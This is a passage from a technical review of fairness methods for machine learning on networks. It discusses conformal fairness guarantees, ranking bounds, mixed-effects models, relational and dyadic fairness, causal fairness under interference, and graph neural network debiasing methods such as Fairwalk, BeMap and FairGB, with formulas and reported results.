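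Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, turn this into a fairness guarantee. Their method compares how often each group's prediction sets include a favourable label, such as "approve". It looks for the strictest cut-off that keeps the difference between groups below a chosen limit. The same cut-off applies to everyone, so the method needs no sensitive attributes at prediction time. It relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. This condition is weaker than independence, and random sampling from a fixed graph satisfies it.

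Small groups remain a problem. One test on Pokec-n combined region and gender into four groups. About 2,200 labelled users were available for setting the cut-off, but splitting them by group and label left fewer than a few hundred in each part, and the measured gap was slightly above the limit of 10 percentage points. This is compatible with the guarantee, which applies to probabilities and not to every sample. If a label is in the prediction sets of 90% of a group, the rate in a random sample of 200 members will typically differ from 90% by about 2 percentage points. A prediction set can also contain both "approve" and "reject", and the lender then still has to decide.

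The reply is sound for a fixed model, but training on the labelled people weakens it. A model trained to satisfy a constraint on 500 people is chosen partly because it looks fair on them, so they are no longer a neutral sample for testing it. The lender can set aside half of them for testing, but then the standard error of the gap rises from 4.5 to 6.3 points, and the lender can't use those labels to decide when to stop training. Even a precise estimate applies to only one trained model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that such estimates leave out uncertainty from the training sample, so a model trained on a different 500 people could have a different gap.

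Labels are also rarely a random sample. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, 8,797 of the 66,569 users in Pokec-n have labels. Splitting these users at random supports conclusions about people with labels, who may differ from the 87% without them. If the lender instead picks 20 workplaces at random and labels everyone in them, the sample is random but clustered, so the design effect applies again.

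The reply has no basis if the lender applies the model to another country, because nobody there could have been in the sample. With data from one network, the lender has in effect a single cluster. More labels from that network improve the lender's estimate for it but do not show how much the gap varies between networks. Vadlamani and colleagues leave settings without exchangeability to future work.

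### A fairness guarantee for rankings

Search results are a simpler kind of dependent data because the clusters are known. *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) treats each query-item pair as a yes-or-no decision about whether to show the item. Different queries are independent, but the items listed for the same query may depend on each other in any way.

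With $N$ queries and $m$ items per query, $m$ colours are enough, so Janson's bound gives an effective sample of $Nm/m=N$. Konstantinov and Lampert combine it with a standard measure of a model's flexibility, the VC dimension $v$. Let $\Gamma$ be the statistical parity gap on future data, $\Gamma_S$ the gap on the training data and $Q$ the smaller group's share of the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

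$$\Gamma\le\Gamma_S+8\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big[v\ln(2eNm/v)+\ln(24/\delta)\big]}{NQ^2}}.$$

Because the bound applies to all models at once, it also covers the one that training selects. The bound shrinks with more queries but not with more items per query. Konstantinov and Lampert consider this unavoidable under their assumptions, because those assumptions allow a query's list to consist of many copies of one item. They expect longer lists to help with real data, and regard the small increase with $m$ inside the logarithm as a side effect of their proof.

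They tested their approach on 652 queries from an academic search engine, with about seven papers per query and two groups defined by the authors' seniority. For a linear model with their nine features, a smaller group of 46% and $\delta=0.05$, the added term is about 9. A gap can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size, although it does show how the error shrinks with more queries. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 11 million queries. Dependence is only part of the reason the term is so large, because it would still be about 3.3 if all the query-paper pairs were independent.

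The method did much better in practice. To reduce the statistical parity gap, it penalises the difference between the groups' average scores. The covariance constraint limits this same difference multiplied by $p(1-p)$. The method uses similar penalties for the equal opportunity gap and for a combination of error rates. Konstantinov and Lampert averaged the results over all penalty strengths that did not significantly reduce ranking quality. On test data, unfairness fell by 27% for the academic queries and by 24% for a set of about a million web questions.

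Another version penalised the gap within each query separately and then averaged the penalties. It increased unfairness by 3% on the academic queries and reduced it by only 2% on the web questions. A list of seven papers may have only a few from one group, so much of the gap within a single query is probably due to chance. Pooling the queries averages out this noise, so a penalty that ignores which query an item belongs to can work well even though the items are dependent.

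### Mixed-effects models for clustered data

Statisticians often handle known clusters with a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own adjustment. Burgard and Pamplona (2024), in *Fair Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, combine this with the covariance constraint. The score of person $j$ in cluster $i$ becomes $\theta^{\top}x_{ij}+b_i$, where $b_i$ raises or lowers the scores of the whole cluster, and the constraint becomes

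$$\left|\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j(s_{ij}-\bar s)\,(\theta^{\top}x_{ij}+b_i)\right|\le c.$$

The constraint includes the adjustments $b_i$, so the model can't favour one group by raising the scores of clusters where that group is the majority. The expression is linear in $\theta$ and the $b_i$ together, so the permitted values still form a convex set. A penalty on $\sum_i b_i^2$ keeps the adjustments small.

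Burgard and Pamplona tested two versions on artificial populations with 100 clusters, training on three to five people from each. One version solves the constrained problem directly. The other, a full mixed model, also estimates how much clusters vary and replaces the constraint with a penalty. They report fairness as the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. The next table gives averages over 100 samples from two populations with a built-in bias.

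| Method | Accuracy, with cluster effects | Ratio, with cluster effects | Accuracy, without cluster effects | Ratio, without cluster effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68% | 0.10 | 79% | 0.04 |
| With covariance constraint | 64% | 0.52 | 69% | 0.52 |
| Constraint and cluster adjustments | 82% | 0.66 | 68% | 0.56 |
| Full mixed model with fairness penalty | 82% | 0.91 | 61% | 0.73 |

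When there were cluster effects, both adapted versions were fairer and far more accurate than the ordinary constraint. But the ordinary constraint reached the same ratio, 0.52, in both populations, so there is no sign in the simulation that cluster effects made it less effective at closing the gap. They did make it less accurate, because it could not use the differences between clusters. Without cluster effects, the full mixed model was still fairer than the ordinary constraint, but its accuracy was 8 points lower. Part of its advantage therefore seems to come from a stricter fairness penalty rather than its treatment of clusters.

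On the Bank data, with housing loans as the sensitive attribute, adding cluster effects without any fairness constraint raised the ratio from 0.36 to 0.77. The covariance constraint alone raised it only to 0.50, and the full mixed model with the fairness penalty reached 0.87. However, this test clustered people by the length of a marketing call. People whose calls lasted equally long have no link to each other, and the bank knows the length only after the call.

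A model of this kind has no estimate of $b_i$ for someone from a new cluster. Nguyen, Wang and Montillo (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing mixed effects deep learning*, therefore tested their method on clusters absent from training. Their neural network has one part for patterns common to all clusters and another for differences between clusters. During training, additional networks learn to recover the sensitive attribute from the predictions and the true labels, and the main network learns to prevent this.

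They trained it to predict high incomes in US census data, using the five most common occupations as clusters, and tested it on people in these and other occupations. They measured fairness by how much the rate of correct positive predictions varied across age groups, which extends the equal opportunity gap to more than two groups. In the training occupations, the standard deviation of these rates fell from 0.162 to 0.022. In the new ones, using only the part of the model common to all clusters, it fell from 0.272 to 0.101. Fairness therefore improved in new clusters too, but the remaining variation between age groups was more than four times as large as in the training clusters.

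Nguyen and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, which is closely related to the covariance constraint. This penalty improved only 18 and 16 of 32 fairness measurements in two sets of tests, while their own method improved 46 of 48 on Adult and 45 of 48 on the larger census dataset. They tested the penalty in a simpler network without the part for cluster differences, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

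## Kinds of unfairness that individual records cannot express

A precise estimate of the parity gap helps only if the gap measures the right thing. Suppose a company has 40 junior employees, all qualified for promotion, each with one supervisor. The table shows how many it promoted.

| Employees | Supervised by a man | Supervised by a woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
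| Men | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The company promoted half of the women and half of the men, so the statistical parity and equal opportunity gaps are both zero. Yet employees had an 80% chance of promotion under a supervisor of their own sex and a 20% chance under a supervisor of the other sex. Reweighing would change nothing, because label and sex are already independent and everyone would get a weight of 1. A fairness constraint would change nothing either, because a model that copied these decisions with scores of 1 and −1 would have zero covariance between sex and score.

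### Groups defined by relationships

*Fairness in Relational Domains* (Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor, 2018) defines groups with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relationships. A "discriminative pattern" consists of two formulas. $F_2$ selects the people to compare, and $F_1$ divides them into a protected and an unprotected group. A workshop paper by the same authors, *Fairness-Aware Relational Learning and Inference* (2018), gives the example of young women with older male supervisors:

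$$F_1[v]=\text{Female}(v),\qquad F_2[v]=\text{Young}(v)\wedge\exists u\,\big(\neg\text{Young}(u)\wedge\neg\text{Female}(u)\wedge\text{Supervise}(u,v)\big).$$

The comparison group is then young men with older male supervisors.

For the 40 employees, a suitable pattern comes from the 2019 version of the work, *A Declarative Approach to Fairness in Relational Domains*. Its protected group contains everyone whose managers all belong to a different group from their own. Here that means ten women and ten men, of whom the company promoted four. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the shares of the protected and unprotected groups that the company turned down, here 0.8 and 0.2. Farnadi and colleagues use three measures:

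| Measure | Formula | Value here | Value for equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | $p_1-p_2$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Risk ratio | $p_1/p_2$ | 4 | 1 |
| Relative chance | $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$ | 0.25 | 1 |

A decision process is δ-fair if the chosen measure is within δ of its value for equal treatment.

A pattern's wording can have surprising effects. In the 2019 paper, "managers" includes indirect ones, so an employee three levels down is protected only if all three people above them belong to the other group. The paper simulates a company of 100 people with five employees per manager and assigns everyone to one of two groups at random. If both groups were equally likely, the protected group would have about 18 members on average. This includes the head of the company, who has no managers and therefore satisfies any statement about all of their managers.

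### Inference under a fairness constraint

Farnadi and colleagues build these groups into FairPSL, an extension of probabilistic soft logic (PSL). A PSL model is a list of weighted rules about statements whose truth values lie between 0 and 1. One rule in their peer-review example is that high-quality papers receive positive reviews. If "this paper is of high quality" has the value 0.9 and "this reviewer is positive" has 0.6, the rule is violated by 0.3. PSL solves for all the unknown truth values together by minimising the weighted sum of violations, which is a convex problem.

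FairPSL adds a constraint to this search. Let $d(v)$ be the truth value of the favourable decision for person $v$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the sizes of the protected group $PG$ and the unprotected group $UG$. For the risk difference, the constraint is

$$-\delta\;\le\;\frac1{n_2}\sum_{v\in UG}d(v)-\frac1{n_1}\sum_{v\in PG}d(v)\;\le\;\delta .$$

This is linear in the decisions, so the problem remains convex. The proof requires group membership to be a yes-or-no value that does not depend on anything the model has yet to infer.

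That condition also limits how much FairPSL adds to what a table can do. If the company can identify the members of the protected group in advance, it can store membership in a column and use that as the sensitive attribute. Reweighing would then give each of the four promoted employees in the group a weight of 2.5. The logic still provides a systematic way to define such columns, and PSL can use links to infer many decisions jointly.

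FairPSL constrains its decisions about the people it is assessing, so the constraint does not have to carry over from training data to new people. But like the covariance constraint, it equalises averages (here of truth values), so the rates of yes-or-no decisions can still differ between groups.

### The peer-review experiment

Farnadi and colleagues tested FairPSL on simulated conference submissions from 20 institutes, with two of 30 reviewers assigned to each paper. They compared student authors outside top-ranked institutes, the protected group, with student authors at top-ranked ones. The model received only whether the summary of each paper's reviews was positive, and its task was to infer which authors should present.

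With δ at 0.001, all three measures came very close to equal treatment. The next table shows the effect on accuracy for the risk difference. Accuracy is measured by the AUC, the probability that, given a random author who should present and a random one who should not, the model ranks the first higher. The first two columns give the chance that a reviewer likes a good paper by a student.

| Other institutes | Top institutes | AUC, PSL | AUC, FairPSL |
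|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.834 | 0.887 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.810 | 0.776 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.762 | 0.793 |

The constraint improved the ranking in the two datasets where reviewers were biased against the protected group's good papers, and worsened it where they were not. This is consistent with the constraint partly undoing the reviewers' bias. But each result comes from a single dataset of about 100 papers, and Farnadi and colleagues conclude only that accuracy is similar.

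The 2019 paper replaces peer review with promotions in the simulated company, where employees may favour their own group. Across its seven datasets, employees' behaviour ranges from always disliking qualified outsiders to always liking unqualified insiders. FairPSL again met the constraints with similar accuracy. In further simulations, discrimination was greater when one group worked only at the bottom of the hierarchy.

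### Two extensions, and a rule against students

*HyperFair* (Dickens, Singh and Getoor, 2020) turns the constraint into a penalty within a PSL model that recommends films. On about 450,000 ratings, the penalty reduced the difference between women's and men's average predicted ratings from 0.0270 to 0.0215, while the prediction error rose from 0.931 to 0.945. A similar penalty in a recommender without PSL reduced the difference from 0.0371 to 0.0106 and left the error at 0.945. When Dickens and colleagues used HyperFair to correct another model's predictions, a larger penalty brought the difference close to zero. HyperFair uses links between similar users to predict ratings, but it compares only women and men, so it adds ordinary group fairness to a relational model and does not express a new kind of unfairness.

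In FairPSL, a person writes the rules. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (Zhang and Ramesh, 2020) introduces Fair-A3SL, which learns the rules by trial and error and gives a lower reward to unfair sets of rules. On simulated peer-review data with no fairness constraint, hand-written rules had a risk difference of 0.277 and learned rules had 0.066, so the rules themselves seem to have caused much of the disparity. One version of Fair-A3SL had a risk difference of 0.006 and an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.0005 and 0.789 for FairPSL. That version also equalised error rates much better than FairPSL did.

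One rule that Fair-A3SL learned predicts a negative summary when a student's paper has a positive review. If the fairness measures compare students at top institutes with other students, as in the original experiment, they can miss a rule that counts against all students.

The main objection to relational patterns is that somebody has to specify them in advance. Farnadi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave automatic discovery to future work. An automatic search would quickly reach groups too small to compare. If a company of 500 records sex and two age bands for employees and their supervisors, there are 16 combinations, with about 31 people in each on average. Adding the supervisor's supervisor makes 64 combinations, with about eight people in each.

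### Fairness of pairs

In link prediction, a model recommends new links, such as friendships or business contacts. Each decision concerns a pair of people. The usual definition, dyadic fairness, requires the model to recommend pairs within a group and pairs across groups at the same rate:

$$P(\hat y=1\mid s_u=s_v)=P(\hat y=1\mid s_u\ne s_v).$$

Suppose a network recommends ten other women to each of 100 women and ten other men to each of 100 men. Everyone gets the same number of recommendations, so a comparison of individuals shows no gap. A dyadic fairness measure would show the segregation because it compares pairs. If the recommendations are mutual, the model has recommended 1,000 of the 9,900 possible same-sex pairs (about 10%) and none of the 10,000 mixed pairs.

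Dyadic fairness can also hide a disparity that a comparison of individuals would reveal. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, object that it combines the same-group pairs from both groups. Suppose the network now recommends 900 pairs of men, 100 pairs of women and 1,010 mixed pairs. The rates for same-sex and mixed pairs are both 10.1%, so dyadic fairness holds. Yet the average man gets 28 recommendations and the average woman gets 12.

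Mattos and colleagues therefore treat the three kinds of pair separately. They also take account of rank, since people pay most attention to the top of a list. For every length $k$, their measure compares the mix of pair types in the top $k$ recommendations, $\hat\pi_k$, with the mix among the existing links, $\pi$:

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac1Z\sum_k\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\pi_k\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

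$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two mixes are the same, and $Z$ is the sum of the rank weights. The MORAL method trains a separate model for each type of pair. It then fills the list from the top, each time choosing the type that brings the mix closest to $\pi$.

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*. They confirmed that the dyadic gap barely changes when recommendations shift from one group's internal pairs to the other's, while NDKL does change. They also found errors in the original code, which computed the target mix from individuals instead of pairs. In their corrected tests on six datasets, MORAL was still the fairest method by NDKL, but its lead was much smaller than first reported. MORAL scored between 0.00 and 0.01, while DetConstSort, an older method that reorders a list, scored between 0.01 and 0.03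 and recommended true links as often as MORAL did. Mattos and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.23 for DetConstSort, with almost no true links on several datasets.

A more serious objection is that NDKL takes the existing network as its target. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that a low NDKL means only that the model does not amplify existing disparities. In one of the Pokec networks, Mattos and colleagues count 66% of links within the larger group, 29% within the smaller and 5% across groups. A list with only pairs from the larger group would have an NDKL of 0.42 (using natural logarithms) and a list with only cross-group pairs would have 3.0, so the measure penalises full integration about seven times as heavily as excluding the smaller group entirely. By contrast, with two groups of equal size, dyadic fairness would require about half of the recommendations to be cross-group,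 because about half of all possible pairs are.

Even then, the new links may not reach the most isolated users, whose contacts all belong to one group. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) observes that a model can meet the dyadic target by adding cross-group links where neighbourhoods are already diverse. These are often its most accurate cross-group predictions, because the people involved already have contacts in common.

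### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the standard version, a Lipschitz condition, for two people $a$ and $b$:

$$D'\big(f(a),f(b)\big)\le L\,D(a,b).$$

$D$ measures how different the two people are, $D'$ measures how different their outcomes are, and the constant $L$ sets how strict the condition is. If $D(a,b)$ is zero, the outcomes must be identical.

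Suppose two groups each have ten applicants, five of whom would repay a loan. A lender approves those five in one group and picks five at random in the other. The statistical parity gap is zero, but the lender treats equally creditworthy people in the second group differently, which violates the Lipschitz condition. The equal opportunity gap would also show the problem, since the lender would approve only about half of the second group's creditworthy applicants.

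On a graph, similarity can depend on people's features, their links or both, and the choice affects which pairs of people are protected. In the earlier line of friendships between Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, Ana and Dev have the same income, but one round of message passing gives them 22.5 and 45. If similarity means having the same income, these different results violate the condition for every value of $L$. The Jaccard index instead measures similarity by links, dividing the number of contacts two people share by the number that at least one of them has. Ana and Dev share no contacts, so their similarity is zero. Ana and Cleo share Ben, which gives them a similarity of one half, although Cleo earns twice as much as Ana.

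Zhang and colleagues describe a method that uses the Jaccard index or a related measure and adds up the differences in outcome, weighted by similarity $S_{ij}$:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_{i<j}S_{ij}\,\|f(i)-f(j)\|^2 .$$

In a segregated network, group discrimination can score as fair when fairness is measured by whether similar people get the same outcome. Suppose friends count as similar, everyone else counts as dissimilar, and 95% of friendships are within a region. A lender that approves everyone in one region and nobody in the other treats friends differently in only 5% of friendships. A lottery that approves half of all applicants would do so in about 50%, so it would score as ten times as unfair as total discrimination by region.

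For each person, another approach ranks everyone else by similarity and requires the model's output to keep the same order. This avoids having to put differences between people and differences between outcomes on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues say it also avoids the need to identify a similarity function, but ranking people by similarity still requires some idea of what makes them similar. The survey also notes that it is unclear which features should count and how much, and that studies have not asked people whether the proposed measures seem fair. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) found few studies that apply individual fairness to the links themselves.

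### Changing one person, or everyone

Causal definitions of fairness are based on how outcomes would differ if people's sensitive attribute were different. This is harder to determine on a graph because of interference, where one person's attributes affect another person's outcome.

Suppose that income in thousands is

$$x_i=40+2s_i+5\bar s_i+u_i,$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the share of person $i$'s contacts who have $s=1$, and $u_i$ stands for all other causes. Changing only person $i$ from $s=0$ to $s=1$ raises that person's income by 2. It also raises the incomes of their contacts, but a test that looks only at person $i$ misses this. Changing everyone from 0 to 1 raises each income by 7. The observed difference between the groups is neither of these in general, since it depends on how many contacts people have in their own group. With two groups of equal size, and other causes unrelated to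 $s$, it is $2+5(2h-1)$, where $h$ is the own-group share.

| Own-group share $h$ | Effect of changing one person | Effect of changing everyone | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 7 | 6.5 |

If a person's own attribute had no effect, and half of everyone's contacts had $s=1$, both groups would have the same average income, so the parity gap would be zero. Changing one person's attribute would not affect that person's income, but changing everyone's would still raise incomes by 5. It is debatable whether this is unfair to a group. People with more $s=0$ contacts earn less, but they are equally common in both groups. The causal definition counts this as bias because the attribute affects outcomes, even though neither group is worse off.

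### A causal model for networks

An ordinary structural causal model describes each variable as a function of its causes and a random term, with the same function for everyone. On a graph, the inputs also include the attributes of people nearby, so people with different neighbourhoods seem to follow different functions, and the standard rules for predicting the effects of a change no longer apply. Dai and colleagues address this with a network structural causal model, which combines a causal diagram of the variables with the graph of who can affect whom.

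Dai and colleagues describe each person's position in the graph with a "colour". Everyone starts with the same colour, and in each round each person gets a new one based on their current colour and their contacts' colours. In the line of four friends, Ana and Dev end up with one colour and Ben and Cleo with another. Dai and colleagues then impose two conditions.

1. *Decomposability.* The influence of the sensitive attribute works in two steps. A function $g$ combines the attributes of a person and their neighbourhood with the person's colour $c$ to give a summary $a$. A second function, the same for everyone, computes the person's features $x$ from $a$ and the random term.

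2. *Graph independence.* The unmeasured causes of $x$ are unrelated to colour.

Under these conditions, the distribution of features if everyone had attribute $s$ is

$$P(x\mid do(s))=\sum_c P(c)\sum_a P(x\mid a)\,P\big(g(s,c)=a\big).$$

The formula sets everyone's attribute to $s$ but keeps the actual mix of network positions.

The method, MPVA, first trains a GNN to compute the summary $a$. A second network encodes what is particular to each person's record and can reconstruct the record from this code and the summary. MPVA then sets everyone's attribute to 1, recomputes the summaries and reconstructs all the records, then repeats this with the attribute set to 0. While training the final classifier, it penalises the difference between the average predictions for the two sets of records.

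Dai and colleagues checked this against a known answer by simulating the influence of neighbours in two datasets based on credit card records. The table gives the true change in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points, when everyone's attribute is changed.

| Training method | Accuracy, D1 | True effect, D1 | Accuracy, D2 | True effect, D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no correction | 96.7% | 19.6 | 97.2% | 68.8 |
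| Parity penalty | 87.4% | 42.2 | 88.3% | 18.7 |
| Causal penalty that ignores links | 90.2% | 19.0 | 90.9% | 69.8 |
| MPVA | 92.6% | 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.7 |

In D2, the uncorrected GCN had a parity gap of 8.3 points, far below the true effect of 68.8. The parity penalty reduced the gap to less than 1 point in both datasets, but in D1 the causal effect more than doubled. The causal penalty that ignores links left the effect almost unchanged. These results are the clearest evidence that a model can satisfy a fairness measure designed for individual records while other people's attributes still strongly affect its predictions. However, the simulation was built to contain such effects and to satisfy MPVA's conditions.

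The results on real data are harder to interpret. On German, the GCN's parity gap was 7.7 points and its estimated causal effect was 60.8. With MPVA, the estimated effect fell to 0.3, but the parity gap rose to 11.4 and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.8%. On Credit, the estimated effect fell from 7.1 to 0.4 and the parity gap from 2.0 to 1.4. The true effects in these datasets are unknown, so the estimates come from MPVA, which was also used to train the classifier to make them small. The links also join clients with similar records, not people who know each other, so it is unclear how one client's sex could affect another's features.

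Graph independence is the more doubtful condition. In a friendship network, it fails if sociable people have more friends and earn more for reasons the data do not include. Dai and colleagues show that the effect then cannot, in general, be determined from observed data. They argue that the condition holds for German and Credit because separate features determine the links. But two features of the same client can easily share an unmeasured cause, such as family wealth. When Dai and colleagues simulated a violation, the error in the estimated effect rose from 0.8 points to 5.9, and to 11.4 with a stronger violation.

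Estimating what would happen if everyone had $s=1$ also requires data on people whose contacts all have $s=1$. If each contact were equally likely to have either value, independently of the others, only about one in 262,000 people with 18 contacts would have such a neighbourhood. The model would then have to extrapolate. The method also assumes a known causal diagram and handles only one sensitive attribute.

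### Supplements to group parity

All four definitions need more data than the parity gaps do. Measuring a relational pattern or estimating a causal effect may require the sensitive attributes of a person's contacts as well as their own. If 90% of users disclose an attribute, each independently, only about 14% of people with 18 contacts will have it recorded for themselves and all their contacts. Individual fairness needs less demographic data, but someone has to decide which people count as similar.

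None of the four criteria can replace group parity. FairPSL includes group parity as a special case, in which the pattern refers only to a person's own attribute, but satisfying another pattern does not guarantee it. Dyadic fairness can hold while men get more than twice as many recommendations as women. A similarity measure based on friendship can favour discrimination by region over a lottery. On the German dataset, the parity gap grew as the estimated causal effect fell. A developer who cares about both group outcomes and links therefore has to measure both, and may have to choose between them.

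Parts of the classical methods can still serve these other aims. Reweighing works for a relational group stored in a column, and it can also treat each pair of people as a row. With two groups of equal size and 5% of links across groups, cross-group links would get a weight of about 10. For a linear classifier, the covariance constraint limits $\theta^{\top}(\bar x_1-\bar x_0)$, the difference between the groups' average scores. A developer could replace $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ with estimates of what the averages would be if everyone had $s=1$ and if everyone had $s=0$, and the constraint would remain convex. The Lipschitz condition can also be written as linear limits on score differences, but Pokec-z would need about 2.3 billion of them, one for each pair of people. Reweighing has no equivalent for these last two definitions, because its weights depend only on how many people have each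 combination of group and label.

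## Adaptations that change neighbourhoods, aggregation or outputs

Most fairness methods designed for GNNs still aim for small parity gaps and do not use relational or causal definitions of fairness. They differ from the classical methods in what they weight or constrain. Some weight a person's contacts instead of weighting labelled people, as reweighing does. The covariance constraint limits the difference between two groups' average scores, while some graph methods remove such differences after every round of message passing.

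All of these methods drop the assumption that a model predicts each person's outcome from that person's record alone. Their main theorems apply to the given graph or to an idealised end of training, so they do not restore the guarantee for new people, which is weaker when data points depend on each other. The methods also differ widely in how much demographic data they need.

| Method | What it changes | Whose sensitive attribute it needs |
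|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk (2019), CrossWalk (2022) | how often a random walk visits each contact | everyone's |
| FairGNN (2021) | the training loss | a small sample of people |
| BeMap (2023) | which contacts take part in message passing | everyone's |
| FairGB (2024) | the training examples and their contacts | labelled people's |
| Grad2Fair (2026) | the weights of misclassified people | nobody's |
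| Fair diffusion (2026) | how fast group differences fade | everyone's |
| FairProp (2026) | the group averages after each round | everyone's |

### Balancing a person's contacts

Fairwalk, which Rahman and colleagues proposed in 2019, belongs to a family of programs that summarise each person's position in a network as a list of numbers, which a classifier can then use. These programs take random walks through the graph, moving from one person to a random contact, then to a contact of that contact, and so on. People who often appear close together on these walks get similar lists.

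Suppose a person has nine male contacts and one female contact. An ordinary walk moves to each of them with a probability of 1/10, so it moves to a man 90% of the time. Fairwalk first chooses a group, with equal chances, and then a contact from that group:

$$P(\text{the woman})=\tfrac12,\qquad P(\text{each man})=\tfrac12\times\tfrac19=\tfrac1{18}.$$

The woman's probability rises from 10% to 50%, and each man's falls to 5.6%. Reweighing preserves the total weight of each group, whereas Fairwalk gives both groups the same total. Fairwalk also ignores labels, so biased past decisions cannot affect the walks, but as Dai and Wang point out, it needs the sensitive attribute of every node.

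Fairwalk can't change the next step for someone whose contacts all belong to one group, which is the usual situation in a segregated network. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts 46,134 such users among the 66,569 in Pokec-n, or 69%. CrossWalk, a later method, also favours steps towards the border between groups, so a walk that starts deep inside one group is more likely to reach the other.

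Kariotakis and Konar tested models on Pokec-z by having them predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label. Fairwalk reduced the difference between the groups' average predictions from 0.091 to 0.055, but its average error was 0.478, compared with 0.199 for a GNN without correction. This may be because Fairwalk uses only the links.

BeMap applies the idea of balance to GNNs, which use features as well as links. Lin and colleagues designed it around their result that the groups' average representations coincide if every neighbourhood has the same mix of groups. They chose an equal mix because a more lopsided target would remove too many links. BeMap works in three steps:

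1. Before training, it counts how many people of each group are within two steps of each person. If the counts are $n_0$ and $n_1$, the person's balance score is $1/(|n_0-n_1|+1)$.
2. In each pass through the training data, it looks at every person together with their contacts. It keeps all members of the smaller group and draws an equal number from the larger one. Contacts with higher balance scores are more likely to stay.
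3. The GNN averages only the people who remain.

A contact whose wider circle has 20 men and 19 women gets a score of 1/2, and a contact with 40 men and one woman gets 1/40, so the first is 20 times as likely to stay. A woman with nine male contacts and one female contact would keep the female contact and two of the men, because she counts as a woman herself. A man with the same contacts would lose all nine men, because he already balances the female contact.

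If everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to the same group, BeMap keeps a quarter of the contacts, but at least four. This reduces amplification but does not remove it. In the simple model of averaging, 18 contacts from a person's own group multiply the separation between groups by $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$, and four multiply it by 2.

On Pokec-z, BeMap reduced a GCN's parity gap from 8.9 percentage points to 0.7, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.9%. Uniform sampling left a gap of 5.0 points, so the balance scores seem to matter on this dataset. On NBA, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 67.8% and the parity gap hardly changed, although the equal opportunity gap fell from 13.1 points to 4.1.

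Wo and colleagues object that dropping links also discards useful information. Their method, Fair-ICD, replaces links. If a person and a contact belong to the same group, it looks for someone in the other group whose features closely resemble the contact's, and links the person to that match instead. In Pokec-n, the number of users without a contact in the other group fell from 46,134 to 8,183, while the average number of contacts stayed the same.

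With Fair-ICD, a GCN's parity gap on Pokec-n fell from 3.8 to 0.7, and accuracy rose slightly, from 68.6% to 69.1%. Wo and colleagues report that edge dropping lowered accuracy to 67.2%. But their figures for edge dropping are identical to those for NIFTY, a method that also flips people's sensitive attributes, and Fair-ICD includes a second component meant to reduce bias. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing links. Fair-ICD also trains the model on friendships that do not exist.

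The link filter that Lu and colleagues published in 2026 is gentler. It drops a selected same-group link with a probability of 10% to 30%, and otherwise reduces its weight to between 70% and 90% of its original value. At the strongest settings, a link keeps 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of its influence on average. If 95% of a person's contacts belong to their own group, filtering all of those links at these settings would lower the group's share of total influence only to about 90%. The filter needs sensitive attributes only during training.

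### Mixing people together with their contacts

Like reweighing, FairGB, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, aims to make the label independent of the sensitive attribute in the training data. It does this with artificial examples, each made by mixing the data of two real people who share either the label or the sensitive attribute, but not both.

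FairGB mixes two people's contacts as well as their features. A random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the first person's share of the mixture.

Suppose M1 and F2, both hired, are partners in the example of the ten job applicants, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The artificial applicant gets 70% of M1's features, 30% of F2's, and the label "hired". Each time a contact is drawn for this applicant, M1's contacts M2, M4 and F1 each have a 0.7/3, or about 23%, chance of being chosen, and F2's contacts M5, F3 and F4 each have a 10% chance.

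If F2's partner is F3, whom the company rejected, the label is a mixture too. The model then trains on 70% of the loss for "hired" plus 30% of the loss for "rejected". F4 knows both women, so her probability is 23% + 10% = 33%.

Partners with the same label give the same totals as reweighing. If $\lambda$ averages one half, the six hired applicants yield mixtures equivalent to three hired men and three hired women, and the four rejected applicants yield mixtures equivalent to two rejected men and two rejected women. Partners with the same sensitive attribute also make the label independent of that attribute, because half of each group's total weight goes to each label.

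Li and colleagues prove that each kind of balance is sufficient on its own. But in most of their experiments, FairGB uses each kind half the time, and this combination does not guarantee that labels are independent of group. For example, if 80% of people belong to one group and 70% have positive labels, the mixtures would have a positive rate of 58% in the larger group and 64% in the smaller one.

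A second component of FairGB adjusts the weights. Li and colleagues argue that equal numbers are not enough, since examples differ in difficulty and in their position in the graph. For each combination $g$ of label and sensitive attribute, they add up the sizes of the gradients, which for logistic loss are the errors $|p-y|$. If this sum is $R_g$, the weight is

$$w_g=\frac{\sum_k R_k}{R_g},$$

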